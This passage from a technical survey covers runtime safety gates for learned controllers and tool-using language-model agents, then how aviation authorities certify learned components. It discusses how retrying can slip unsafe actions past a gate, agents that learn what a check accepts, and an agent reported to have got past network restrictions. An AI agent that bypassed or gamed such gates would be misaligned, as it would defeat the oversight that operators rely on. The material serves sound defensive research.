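This is 40 percent for 10 tries and 92 percent for 50. Retrying alone produces these rates, even if the controller isn't hostile and knows nothing about the gate.

The inflation depends on how the gate's errors are related. If one sensor fault causes all of them, the gate admits either every unsafe action or none, and the probability of admitting at least one stays at 5 percent however often the controller tries. In the worst case, no two errors occur together, and the probabilities add up to kα for k tries, which is 50 percent for 10 tries and 100 percent for 20. Engineers who know only the 5 percent figure therefore know only that the risk for 10 tries is between 5 and 50 percent.

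Programs that write code by trial and error have the same problem. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studies language models that produce solutions until one passes a set of tests. More attempts cannot lower the rate at which wrong solutions pass the tests. When the paper accounts for the harm from wrong solutions, the best number of attempts is often below ten.

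Limiting the controller to ten tries and testing each at 0.5 percent may not be enough, because each refusal gives the controller information. *Bounded Loops* (2026), which concerns software agents that repeat a task until a check passes, warns that α may rise from one attempt to the next because the agent learns what the check accepts. It is safer to correct for the number of possible actions than for the number of tries. If the machine has only 50 possible commands and the gate tests each at 0.1 percent, the probability that the gate would admit any unsafe command is at most 5 percent by the union bound, however often the controller tries.

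### Certifying the whole set at once

Wan and colleagues make this the general rule. Before each decision, the gate computes a certified set of all the actions it would accept. The gate fails if this set contains even one unsafe action. Engineers have to bound the probability of this failure, and a gate that meets the bound has setwise soundness. In the example with ten unsafe candidates, each has a 5 percent chance of passing, but the certified set has a 40 percent chance of containing at least one.

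For a single decision, setwise soundness is exactly what a guarantee for every possible controller requires. The highest probability with which any controller can get an unsafe proposal carried out equals the probability that the certified set contains an unsafe action. The proof has two parts:

- If the machine carries out an unsafe proposal, that proposal was in the certified set, because the gate accepts nothing else. The set therefore contained an unsafe action.
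- If the set contains an unsafe action, a controller that knows the true state and the set can propose that action, and the gate will accept it.

The second part relies on a controller that has more information than any real one. When the set contains an unsafe action, a real controller may choose badly only some of the time, so its risk can be lower. But engineers who want to replace the controller without repeating the safety argument can't assume that the next one will have as little information. The equivalence also concerns only which proposals the gate admits. An action that is unsafe in this sense lacks a proof of recovery but may still be harmless.

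The braking car with imprecise sensors shows how such a gate works. At a measured gap of 11 m and a speed of 10 m/s, the car had to brake at about 4.5 m/s² or more to allow for the worst case, so the certified set is every braking command from about 4.5 to 5 m/s². This set depends on the measurements and not on the proposals, so a planner could submit a thousand commands without making the gate more likely to accept an unsafe one. A barrier filter also computes a set of acceptable commands, and Simplex is the special case with one proposal and a known state.

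The gate can use the controller's suggestions as long as they only shrink the set of commands it certifies. For example, it can certify a few suggested commands instead of every possible one. But it must not skip the check when the controller reports high confidence, because an unsafe controller could then avoid the check by always reporting high confidence.

### The risk over a whole run

To extend the guarantee to a whole run, Wan and colleagues separate errors about the state from errors in the admission rule. At each step, the gate keeps a set of states that the system might be in, given its measurements. The sequence of these sets is called a confidence tube. The gate should admit only actions that are safe in every state in the current set. For any controller, the probability of a violation during the run is then at most

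Γ + Σεₜ + η.

Each term covers one way in which the argument can fail:

- Γ is the probability that the true state is ever outside the tube.
- εₜ is the probability that the admission calculation at step t accepts an action that is unsafe somewhere in the tube.
- η is the residual risk in the design-time proof, which covers the fallback and the model of the machine.

If none of these failures occurs, every admitted action is safe in the true state and every use of the fallback works, so the run is safe. By the union bound, the probability of an unsafe run is therefore at most the sum of the failure probabilities. That sum has no term for the controller, so the bound still holds if engineers replace the controller during a run.

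The middle term grows with the length of the run. Suppose Γ is 0.001, η is 0.0001, and the gate tests actions by random simulation with an error probability εₜ of 0.00001 at each step. Over 1,000 decisions, the middle term adds 0.01 and the total is 0.0111. If the gate instead checks by fixed arithmetic that each action is safe throughout the tube, as in the car example, it cannot accept an action that fails this check, so every εₜ is zero and the total is 0.0011. The gate can still be wrong about the state, but Γ already covers that error.

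The tube has to cover the whole state for the whole run, and Wan and colleagues describe two common mistakes in calculating its probability. One is to combine separate 95 percent intervals for each variable. With 13 independent variables, all the intervals are correct at once only 51 percent of the time. For normally distributed errors, a joint 95 percent guarantee that doesn't assume independence needs intervals of about 2.89 standard deviations on either side instead of 1.96.

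The other mistake is to apply a guarantee for one moment to the whole run, as can happen when a conformal check is repeated. Engineers can instead use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals designed so that, with a stated probability, every interval contains the true value. This guarantee holds even if the gate uses the data to decide when to measure or stop.

### A sound fallback and no other route to the motors

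The fallback must be safe from every state in which the gate might call it, provided the certified sets have been correct up to then. Wan and colleagues assume a proof of this and include its residual risk in η. Most of the work on recoverable sets and barrier functions therefore enters their analysis only through η.

The bound also assumes the no-bypass rule, so it no longer holds if the controller can reach the motors directly. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had got past network restrictions, a failure of this assumption in a software system. Statistical tests of the gate's decisions cannot reveal a route around the gate, so evidence for this assumption has to come from the design of the hardware, network and access rights.

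### State estimates that hold for every controller

The tube's guarantee must hold whatever the controller does. The tube meets this condition automatically if a sensor's error never exceeds a known limit. Statistical tubes meet it if their proof depends only on the sensor noise, not on how the controller chose its actions. Such proofs exist for estimating fixed quantities in linear models, but Wan and colleagues note that estimating a changing state requires further assumptions.

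A conformal threshold calibrated on one controller's runs does not meet the condition, because another controller may take the system into states where the errors are larger. Wan and colleagues give the example of Hu's *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, in which a simulated car meets a person crossing the road and estimates whether the person is a pedestrian or a Segway rider and where they are heading. The filter ignores any type of person whose estimated probability is below a threshold, set at 20 percent for pedestrians and riders. This narrows the range of movements the car has to prepare for.

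Ignoring unlikely cases makes the filter much more useful. In 1,000 trials against an opponent trained to cause collisions, the filter kept the car safe in 94.3 percent and let the car complete its task in 99.8 percent. The rates for a filter without these estimates were 77.7 and 37.6 percent, respectively. The second filter was designed for the worst case, so its low safety rate probably reflects errors in the neural network that approximates it. The comparison therefore doesn't show that ignoring unlikely cases is safer in principle.

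Hu then ran 20,000 simulations to certify the filter. There were 438 failures, which supports a safety rate of at least 97.34 percent with 99.999 percent confidence. The car's estimate of the person was wrong in 475 runs, including 338 of the 438 failures. Hu therefore trained a classifier to predict when the estimate would be reliable and certified the filter only for starting states the classifier accepted. Another 20,000 runs from these states had 107 failures, which supports a safety rate of at least 99.21 percent.

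Both figures apply to one driving policy and one fixed opponent, and Hu says they are not worst-case guarantees. He argues that a less aggressive opponent would usually cause fewer failures, which is plausible, but this doesn't cover a new driving policy that takes the car into different situations. The simulated opponent learned to move in ways that kept the car uncertain about what kind of person it was dealing with. A planner that retries until the filter accepts a proposal could similarly end up selecting proposals that the filter wrongly accepts, even if it wasn't designed to. The certificate therefore holds only for the combination of filter, driving policy and opponent, and engineers need new runs when they replace the policy.

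### When the sensors cannot tell two states apart

A gate can achieve a low risk by refusing everything, so Wan and colleagues also ask how useful a reliable gate can be. Take two possible states and an action that is safe in the first but unsafe in the second. Let

- ᾱ be the probability that the certified set contains an unsafe action in the second state,
- β be the probability that the gate refuses the action in the first state, where it is safe, and
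- δ be the total variation distance between the measurements in the two states, the largest difference in the probability of any event.

Then every possible gate satisfies

ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1.

The proof starts from the second state, where the gate admits the action with probability at most ᾱ. The gate's decision depends only on the measurements and its own random choices, so moving to the first state can raise this probability by at most δ. The gate therefore admits the safe action with probability at most ᾱ + δ and refuses it with probability at least 1 − ᾱ − δ.

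Suppose the braking car is 13.6 m from the wall at 10 m/s and the planner proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s². The gate requires 11.41 m on a dry road and 14.0 m on a wet one, where the brakes are weaker, so the proposal is safe only on the dry road. If δ = 0.2 and the gate may wrongly accept the acceleration on a wet road with probability at most 0.001, it must refuse it at least 79.9 percent of the time on a dry road. No algorithm can refuse less often with the same measurements and error limit. If the sensors respond identically to both surfaces, δ is zero and the minimum refusal rate rises to 99.9 percent.

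More measurements help only if they contain information about the difference, and they may help slowly. If a sensor's noise is normally distributed and a wet road shifts its readings by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, δ is only about 0.04 for one reading. Admitting the safe action 90 percent of the time at the same risk requires a δ of at least 0.899, which takes about 1,080 independent readings, or almost two minutes at ten per second.

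Wan and colleagues name three ways to operate safely without resolving the ambiguity:

- Engineers can exclude the dangerous state at design time, for instance by using the car only on an indoor track that is always dry.
- The gate can admit only actions that are safe in both states. At 13.6 m, coasting for 0.1 s leaves 12.6 m. The car needs 12.5 m to stop on a wet road, so coasting is safe on either surface.
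- If no proposal is safe in both states, the fallback takes over. At 12.5 m, the car has to brake fully in case the road is wet.

Each of the three has a drawback, such as a smaller operating range or slower driving. They are the only options for a gate that must be safe in every state it can't exclude. Engineers who accept a limited risk in the ambiguous cases have other options, but the inequality still applies.

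### What the theorems leave open

The proofs are short and need few assumptions about the machine or its sensors, but Wan and colleagues report no experiments. We therefore do not know how large the certified sets would be for a real vehicle, or how often a planner would find an acceptable action before the fallback took over. A tube wide enough to hold for every controller could make the gate reject almost every proposal.

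The theorems also do not explain how to compute which actions are safe in each state. They show how to account for the risk once engineers have these sets of safe actions. Engineers still face the difficulties of earlier methods, such as finding a barrier function for a system with many variables or modelling a slippery floor.

The theory covers only one gate. With several gates on separate channels, what one gate can infer about the state depends on what the others have admitted, and Wan and colleagues say their accounting would have to be redone. This matters in the open mobile networks that Belter and Głąbowski describe, where independently developed control programs can run in overlapping areas and change the same settings. Existing safeguards mostly follow fixed rules, and some undo a change only after performance has dropped.

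### A gate for software agents that learns from logs

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) presents a gate for language-model agents and tests it with retries. These agents act through tool calls, such as a command to read or delete a file. The gate must limit the probability of irreversible harm before the task ends.

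The method works as follows:

1. Engineers choose a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent can write files or is inside a protected directory. These facts define a finite number of states.
2. They list the possible results of each type of call in each state. Logs of earlier runs show how often each result occurred.
3. The method surrounds these frequencies with a confidence set that contains the true probabilities.
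4. It computes the highest probability of harm over the whole task, assuming the worst permitted call at every step and the worst probabilities in the confidence set.
5. If the result is above the chosen limit, it removes permitted calls one at a time, starting with those that reduce the risk most for the least loss of useful work.

The result is a list of permitted calls for each state, and the bound applies to every agent restricted to these lists. A call to stop and hand over to a human is always on the list, so a refused agent has a safe alternative. A refusal changes neither the state nor the list, so an agent can't get a forbidden call accepted by retrying. In the tests with language models, the gate refused forbidden calls and let the agent try again, but ended the task at the fourth refusal in a row.

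Baheri and Wei tested one gate with seven controllers, six of them built on open-weight language models. None of the 1,050 episodes ended in harm. If the episodes were independent, the harm rate for that mixture of controllers and tasks is at most 0.29 percent, at 95 percent confidence. In a file-system test, the gate stayed safe against a hazard that was absent from the logs, while a method that relied directly on the logged frequencies certified the system as safe and failed. The gate could allow for the hazard because its list of possible results included some that were not in the logs.

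The confidence sets need a lot of data when harm is rare. Suppose a call has two possible results, one of them harmful, and the method must cover 100 combinations of state and call at 95 percent confidence overall. After 1,000 logged uses without harm, the upper bound on the probability of harm is still 6.4 percent per call. Lowering the bound to 0.1 percent would take about 4.1 million uses. The formula for clean test runs would require only about 7,600 at the same confidence, so a confidence set designed for rare events could make the gate much less restrictive.

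The bound also assumes that, given the state and the type of call, the rest of the conversation does not affect what happens next. If deleting a file is harmless in one directory and disastrous in another, engineers must include the directory in the state or the type of call. Baheri and Wei allow small departures from this assumption, but even these can raise the bound considerably. If the earlier conversation can shift the probability of any result by up to half a percentage point, the bound for a 20-call task rises by up to 10 percentage points.

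This gate also avoids the problem of ambiguous measurements by assuming that the state is known exactly. That assumption may be reasonable for file permissions, but less so for whether a document contains private information. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) handles such uncertain facts with a monitor that takes upper and lower limits on their probabilities, for example from a detector of personal data. The monitor bounds the risk of a violation over the whole run without assuming that the facts are independent.

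### Gates that judge each proposal

Many harmful requests can't be identified by checking a short list of facts, so some designs ask other language models to judge them. In *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026), a panel of models votes on each change that an agent proposes to a company's cloud systems. Changes need signed approval, and He and Yu prove that none can bypass the panel if the gate handles every change and its keys are secure. The proof doesn't cover the panel's judgement. In tests, the panel approved 0.3 percent of unsafe changes, compared with 18.5 percent when the agent reviewed its own proposals. In a simulation where the panel's members always made their mistakes together, it approved 8.4 percent.

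The 0.3 percent applies to one submission, and He and Yu do not analyse what happens when an agent rewords a refused request and submits it again. If the panel's errors were independent, it would have a 26 percent chance of approving at least one of 100 unsafe requests. Real errors are probably correlated, which could lower the risk, but an agent that learns from refusals could raise it.

The test data also provide less evidence than 600 independent tests would, because the panel judged 120 unsafe scenarios five times each. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) points out that a checker's mistakes repeat on the same task, so engineers should count separate tasks instead of runs. In its own data, four wrong approvals all came from one task, which raised the upper bound on the error rate from about 0.20 to 0.37. Counted this way, 120 scenarios with no errors would still only support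 an upper bound of about 2.5 percent on the error rate, at 95 percent confidence.

Logs can't show how an agent behaves after a refusal if the gate in use never refused anything. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) recorded 7,200 episodes of an agent running commands in an isolated test environment, then considered two new gates that would refuse risky commands and let the agent retry. They could not tell from the log alone whether either gate was acceptable. They then restored the saved state at each point where a gate would have refused a command and ran only the rest of the episode. This led to the same decisions as live tests, with half as many calls to the agent. In a separate test, the predictions were wrong when the agent had been told about the gate.

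If a gate judges proposals one by one, its risk depends on what the agent tries next, so engineers need such reruns to establish that risk. With a setwise guarantee, they need the reruns only to measure how much work the agent can still complete.

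## Certifying an aircraft that contains a learned component

An aircraft needs an aviation authority's approval before it can carry passengers. To get the onboard software approved, its maker usually follows DO-178C, a standard that both the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept. DO-178C requires evidence that the software meets its requirements and confidence that it contains no unintended functions. Tests can show that a neural network meets its requirements in the cases tested, but not what else it has learned. Some engineers therefore propose a runtime layer that keeps any unintended behaviour from endangering the aircraft.

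### Traceability and structural coverage

Under DO-178C, the amount of evidence depends on the software's design assurance level. Level A applies to software whose failure could be catastrophic, and level D to software whose failure would have only minor effects. At the higher levels, engineers trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. They also write tests from the requirements and measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code those tests execute.

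Suppose a fuel program contains a branch that shuts off a pump when a sensor reading is negative, and no requirement covers that behavior. Tests written from the requirements never execute the branch, so the coverage report shows a gap. The engineers then have to find out whether they forgot a test, forgot a requirement or wrote a function that was not requested.

A neural network's code has few branches. It consists mostly of multiplications and additions, and the same lines run for every input, so a single test case can achieve 100 percent coverage of the code (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*). For one of the ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks, that test would exercise only one of up to 2^300 on-off patterns of the network's units. Engineers also can't trace a network's weights or lines of code to a requirement, because neither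 represents design choices (Cofer, 2023, *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*).

Cofer gives an example of what these methods can miss. Engineers at Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, used a formal verifier to analyse a collision avoidance network from Boeing. They confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 m away. They also found that it does not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. A coverage report would not have revealed this failure, because the same code runs whether or not the aircraft turns.

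Most of this obstacle disappears at level D. According to Cofer, engineers test level D software as a black box against its requirements, and they need very little evidence about its implementation and none about unintended functions.

### Three billion hours without a failure

Authorities rely on the development process because nobody can measure very low failure rates by testing. If failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the probability of none in T hours is e^(−λT). To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below λ, engineers need this probability to be at most 0.05, so

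T ≥ ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ.

This is the bound for clean test runs, with hours in place of runs. The table applies it to the usual limits for large passenger aircraft.

| Effect of the failure | Usual software level | Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one aircraft in constant flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | D | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months |
| Major | C | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years |
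| Hazardous | B | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| Catastrophic | A | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

A hundred aircraft flying around the clock would log enough hours to meet the target for major failures in four months, but would need 3,400 years to meet the target for catastrophic ones. A single catastrophic failure during that time would raise the requirement from 3 billion to 4.7 billion flight hours. Even at only 50 percent confidence, the requirement would be about 690 million hours, or 79,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

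In *Bridging the Gap*, Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023) put the requirement at hundreds of billions of hours. They cite a study of how many miles autonomous cars would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability, so they probably confused miles with hours. Three billion hours is also infeasible, so the correction doesn't weaken their argument.

A Bayesian calculation gives a similar number. Suppose engineers start by considering every failure rate equally plausible. After T hours without a failure, the probability of another t hours without one is T/(T + t). A clean record of 10,000 hours therefore gives only an even chance of 10,000 more. To bring the probability of failure in the next hour down to one in a billion, engineers need a clean record of about a billion hours. Shorter tests are enough only if they already have strong evidence of another kind, such as a proof.

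### A taxiing aircraft with several monitors

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) demonstrates how a runtime layer could supply such evidence. Collins Aerospace and its partners built the demonstration around Boeing's taxi system, which uses a camera-based neural network. The design follows ASTM F3269-17, a standard practice for runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft that contain complex functions. The long-term goal is for the FAA to accept the monitors as sufficient, so that developers could improve the complex function without recertifying the vehicle.

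Three monitors estimate the distance between the aircraft and the centre line without using the network:

- The satellite monitor adds up the velocities from the GPS receiver. It is the preferred source.
- The vision monitor finds the painted line in the camera image with conventional edge and pattern detection. It takes over if GPS is unavailable or less accurate, and it also corrects the satellite monitor's position.
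- The inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations, starting from the best estimate of the other two. It serves when neither of them is available.

The order reflects how fast the errors grow. A GPS velocity error of 0.05 m/s produces a position error of 3 m after a minute. An acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² produces a position error of only 0.5 m after ten seconds but 18 m after a minute, because it is integrated twice. The inertial monitor can therefore be used during a short gap but not for a long taxi.

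A selector chooses the monitor whose estimate has the highest confidence. A contingency manager then uses this estimate to issue one of three commands: NORMAL, SLOW or HALT. It takes into account both the aircraft's present position and where the aircraft would stop if it braked now. Another monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the network's training data, which helps determine when the system can return to normal operation.

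The SLOW command exists because stopping on a runway is undesirable. An aircraft that moves at 10 m/s, brakes at 2 m/s² and points 5 degrees away from the centre line needs 25 m to stop and drifts 2.2 m sideways on the way. To stay within 8 m of the centre line, it has to start braking before it is 5.8 m from the line. At 5 m/s it needs 6.25 m to stop and drifts 0.5 m, so it can continue until it is about 7.5 m from the line. The lower speed gives the network time to improve its estimate and may make a halt unnecessary.

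The contingency manager accounts for the stopping distance, which the monitor derived from TaxiNet's weakest assumption does not. Its prediction is a form of the recoverable-set check from Simplex, with braking to a stop as the fallback.

### From contracts to an assurance case

The team described the system's components and connections in AADL, a language for modelling system architectures. They attached contracts to the components and used a tool called AGREE to check that the contracts fit together. For a system of this kind, the contracts could be:

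1. The selected monitor's estimate differs from the true position by no more than its stated uncertainty.
2. The contingency manager commands HALT in time whenever the predicted stopping point, with this uncertainty added, would otherwise lie beyond the edge.
3. The brakes slow the aircraft at least as strongly as the prediction assumes.

Together they imply that the aircraft stays on the runway, and none of them concerns the accuracy of the neural network.

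AGREE analyses only the model, and the aircraft's software could still differ from it. To close part of this gap, the team automatically generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, along with proofs that the programs are correct. Another tool, Resolute, links the safety argument to the architecture model. If an engineer deletes a monitor from the model, the claims that depend on that monitor should no longer hold.

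The proofs cover how the system chooses among its estimates and reacts to them, but they don't establish that the estimates are accurate. Cofer describes the monitors' algorithms as "verified (or verifiable)", so some verification remains to be done. He also notes that engineers may not always find monitors and a fallback that are easier to verify than the network they guard, which is an open problem for the whole approach.

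### A network that had seen only the morning

To test the architecture, the team deliberately trained a network badly, using only images taken in the morning, and then ran the system at four in the afternoon, when the light and shadows were different. The network behaved unsafely without the runtime layer, as the team intended, but when the layer was active, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. The team also trained a network only on afternoon images and ran it at noon, and the system issued SLOW and HALT commands based on the predicted distance from the line.

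Collins Aerospace presents the result as evidence that the monitors work when the learned component has a defect. Cofer reports no failure rates, so the result is evidence that the mechanism works, but it can't be used to estimate how often. The defect was also favourable to the design because it affected only the network, while the sensors, map and brakes worked as the monitors assumed.

The partners later applied the approach to collision avoidance, where a neural network and a conventional backup planner each propose a way around another aircraft. The runtime layer predicts both aircraft's paths, checks whether the proposed manoeuvre keeps them far enough apart, and selects one of the two plans. The demonstrations included moving storm cells and, again, an intentionally defective network.

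### When small probabilities multiply

A runtime layer can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed, because an accident requires two failures. Suppose the network makes a dangerous error at most once in 1,000 hours, and the runtime layer fails to handle at most one such error in a million. The accident rate is then at most

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

At 95 percent confidence for each figure, testing the network takes about 3,000 failure-free hours. Testing the runtime layer takes about three million staged emergencies, or 50,000 hours if each lasts a minute. That is a large campaign, but 60,000 times shorter than three billion hours.

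The second number has to be the probability that the runtime layer fails given that the network has just made a dangerous error, not the layer's failure rate in ordinary operation. Suppose tests show only that the network fails in one hour in 1,000 and the runtime layer in one hour in a million. If the runtime layer fails only in hours when the network also fails, both fail in one hour in a million, which is a thousand times more often than multiplying the two rates suggests.

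Shared causes make such coincidences more likely. Suppose 1 percent of the network's dangerous errors happen in low sun, which also blinds the monitor's camera. These errors alone would cause accidents at a rate of 10⁻³ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵ per hour, 10,000 times the target. The target can be met only if fewer than one in a million dangerous errors have a cause that also disables the monitor. The 3,000 hours of network tests can't establish this because no dangerous errors occurred in them, so engineers had no causes to examine.

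Separate sensors and separate programming teams help but don't guarantee independence, because some conditions are difficult for every design. Failures can cluster in those conditions, as camera errors do in glare. If two systems each fail in one situation in 1,000, but only in the same 1 percent of situations, such as heavy rain, each fails in a tenth of those situations. Both then fail together in about 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000, of all situations. If their failures were independent, the rate would be one in a million.

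The taxi demonstration has several possible shared causes of failure. The neural network and the vision monitor both use camera images, so a dirty lens could cause errors in both. The vision monitor corrects the satellite monitor's position, and the inertial monitor starts from a position supplied by one of the other two. If the vision monitor mistakes a painted edge line for the centre line, the error can spread to the other monitors. A wrong braking profile would make the predicted stopping point wrong whichever monitor the selector chose. These dependencies make the system more available, because one source can replace or correct another, but an analyst can no longer multiply the three monitors' failure probabilities.

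The calculation should also include unnecessary interventions. If the monitors halt the aircraft unnecessarily once in 100 hours, and one in 10,000 of those halts leads to a collision with another aircraft on the runway, the runtime layer causes accidents at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour. The demonstration's requirement to minimise stops on the runway is therefore a safety requirement as well as a practical one.

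A proof about the runtime layer removes the need for the staged emergencies, but shared causes of failure remain a problem. If the proof is correct, the layer can fail only when one of the proof's assumptions is false, for instance because a sensor's error exceeds its bound, the processor stops or the fallback runs late. Engineers still have to show that whatever triggers the network's error does not also break one of these assumptions. They can support this by giving the network and the runtime layer separate power supplies, processors and sensors, and by analysing which events would affect both.

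### A neural controller under the military criteria

Rowanhill and colleagues examined how a runtime layer could fit into MIL-HDBK-516C, a set of US military certification rules. They considered a neural controller whose every command passes through an active set invariance filter, the barrier-based type described earlier for the docking spacecraft. MIL-HDBK-516C assumes that engineers can verify the controller directly. Its implicit argument is that the aircraft is safe if the controller and the vehicle each have certain verified properties. With a filter, engineers must also verify properties of the filter, but the properties they must verify for the controller and the vehicle are simpler.

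They went through the criteria in sections 14 and 15, which cover system safety and software. Where the prescribed verification method was practicable for a neural controller, they left it unchanged. They found only two criteria for which an argument about the filter should replace direct verification:

- Criterion 14.3.3 requires an evaluation of whether the software contributes to hazards. The filter can satisfy it only in part, for those hazards that its safety constraints exclude.
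- Criterion 15.2.3 requires a plan for verifying all of the system's functions. Rowanhill and colleagues list no limitation here.

The second entry seems generous. Their argument concerns keeping the aircraft within its safety constraints. But a flight controller usually has other functions, such as following a route, and a filter that blocks unsafe commands provides no evidence that the network performs them.

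All the other criteria in these sections still apply to the network. It remains a safety-supporting element, and nearly all the tasks it takes part in count as safety-critical. The engineers have to test it in representative scenarios and show that they have dealt with ordinary software faults and hardware failures. They also need other evidence for any hazard that the filter's constraints don't cover. For example, a filter that enforces a permitted area and a minimum distance from other aircraft does not prevent the aircraft from running out of fuel.

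The argument for the filter must show that every command from the network passes through the filter, and that the filter outputs only commands that satisfy the constraints. The second claim requires an algorithm that always finishes in time, a correct barrier function for each constraint, and proof that the filter can satisfy all the barrier conditions together.

Rowanhill and colleagues count 51 pieces of evidence an applicant would have to collect, although the categories in their table add up to 55. Eleven are proofs, equations or other mathematical analyses. Many of the rest concern whether the mathematics describes the real aircraft. These include simulations, expert reviews and a table of limits on disturbances such as wind. An authority also has to approve the safety constraints. The argument is therefore inductive, and a correct theorem about the filter is only one part of it.

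The study describes an abstract architecture, not an application for a particular aircraft. Rowanhill and colleagues ran out of time to analyse other important sections, including two on systems and control behaviour. Those sections could raise further difficulties because a filter changes an aircraft's response to commands. Rowanhill and colleagues also cite earlier work that concluded a Simplex switch could satisfy the military criteria for a simple adaptive controller.

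### EASA's rules and what a monitor can contribute

EASA started with general guidance and is now turning it into rules. In November 2025 it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the European Union's AI Act. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general specifications to individual areas of aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that it was planned for 2026, but it had not appeared by September.

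The technical guidance is in a series of concept papers. Issue 02, from March 2024, covers systems that assist or cooperate with people. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent. Comments on this version closed on 12 August.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will initially accept a learned component only if its assurance level is below A and B and its developers trained it offline from labelled examples. Many controllers in the studies of filters and switches were trained by reinforcement learning, so they would not qualify. EASA also does not let developers lower a learned component's assurance level merely because it is part of a larger system. Adding a runtime layer around a network therefore does not automatically make the network less critical. In conventional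 design, engineers can sometimes assign a component a lower level if an independent one would contain its failure. Bezzecchi and colleagues don't say whether EASA would accept a runtime monitor as a reason to lower a network's level.

EASA's guidance sets numbered objectives for applicants, and a monitor could help with some more than others. For a network that follows a centre line, the objectives might divide as follows.

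| What the applicant has to show | What a runtime monitor can contribute |
|---|---|
| The intended use, functions and operating conditions are defined | Nothing directly, but the monitor needs these definitions to know what to check |
| The training and test data are complete, accurate and correctly labelled | Nothing before deployment; recorded alarms can reveal gaps later |
| The model performs well on independent data, with a measurable limit on errors for new inputs | No such limit, but a check for unfamiliar images or impossible outputs |
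| People can understand the outputs, or other measures reduce the remaining risk | A fallback when the estimate is doubtful, and a reason for the alarm |
| The system records data for safety assessment in service | A log of alarms, interventions and the conditions around them |

Some of these checks need no knowledge of the aircraft's true position. At 5 m/s, with a heading at most 35 degrees from the line, the aircraft can move at most 0.29 m sideways in a tenth of a second. If the estimated position jumps by 2 m in that time, at least one of the two estimates is wrong. Engineers can write such a condition in temporal logic, for instance that no more than two jumps occur in any second, and have the aircraft switch to a fallback when the condition fails. The check would miss a constant error, such as an estimate that is always 3 m too far left.

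In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says authorities should ask applicants about operational monitoring, including how they will detect and manage falling performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour after deployment. Operational monitoring can take place over months and lead to a software update, whereas a runtime monitor has to act within seconds. The runtime monitor's logs could also be used for operational monitoring. Bezzecchi and colleagues list runtime monitors, alongside formal analysis of networks, among the emerging methods being studied as ways to meet EASA's objectives.

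### The FAA and the joint industry standard

The FAA works from individual applications towards general rules. Its 2024 roadmap, as summarised by Bezzecchi and colleagues, sets out principles and leaves detailed certification rules for later. The FAA prefers to use existing procedures where they are adequate and will start with less critical functions. The roadmap distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" systems, which continue to change, and initial approvals will cover only the fixed kind. Where existing methods don't fit, the FAA and the applicant agree on a method for that case in a document called an issue paper.

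The FAA has also told manufacturers that they will have to specify and demonstrate certain characteristics of a trained model, including its precision, expected error, sensitivity to small changes in the input and behaviour outside the intended operating conditions. A runtime monitor could detect when the system leaves those conditions, but it would not replace the evidence about the model itself. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues' summary, the roadmap has no specific rule on how much credit an applicant gets for a runtime monitor.

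Both authorities take part in a joint SAE International and EUROCAE committee that is writing a standard for machine learning in aviation, designated ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It was due in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The first American ballot alone produced about 1,800 comments.

The first issue of SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) covers only models trained offline from labelled examples, for functions that the safety assessment assigns to level C or lower. In the committee's summary, these restrictions and controls on data and development are the main protection against unforeseen behaviour. The summary does not discuss runtime assurance. It treats a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, whereas runtime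 assurance assumes that the model may be wrong. A separate report on reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027.

The FAA objects that the draft concentrates on the development process instead of on evaluating the finished model, while EASA's main concern is whether the draft will be ready in time to support EASA's own rules. The committee has not agreed on any initial guidance for level A and B functions. The cap at level C roughly matches what testing can establish, since a fleet can accumulate 300,000 hours within a normal development programme but not 30 million.

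### Approvals so far

The best-documented American case is an advisory function that does not control the aircraft. Collins Aerospace used a small neural network to recommend cruising altitudes to pilots, replacing a conventional algorithm that needed more computing power. The company chose a level D function because the pilot can ignore a bad recommendation. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA approved a method for Collins to show compliance, set out in an issue paper and based on the network's design, training data and test results. The network received no relief for being only one part of a larger program.

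In Europe, the first candidates for certification also inform pilots instead of controlling the aircraft. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, named systems that warn of a runway overrun, followed by systems that detect other aircraft. According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, EASA's programme manager for AI said that a traffic detection system might be certified early in 2026, with continuous safety assessment once in service. That assessment would add evidence while the system operates.

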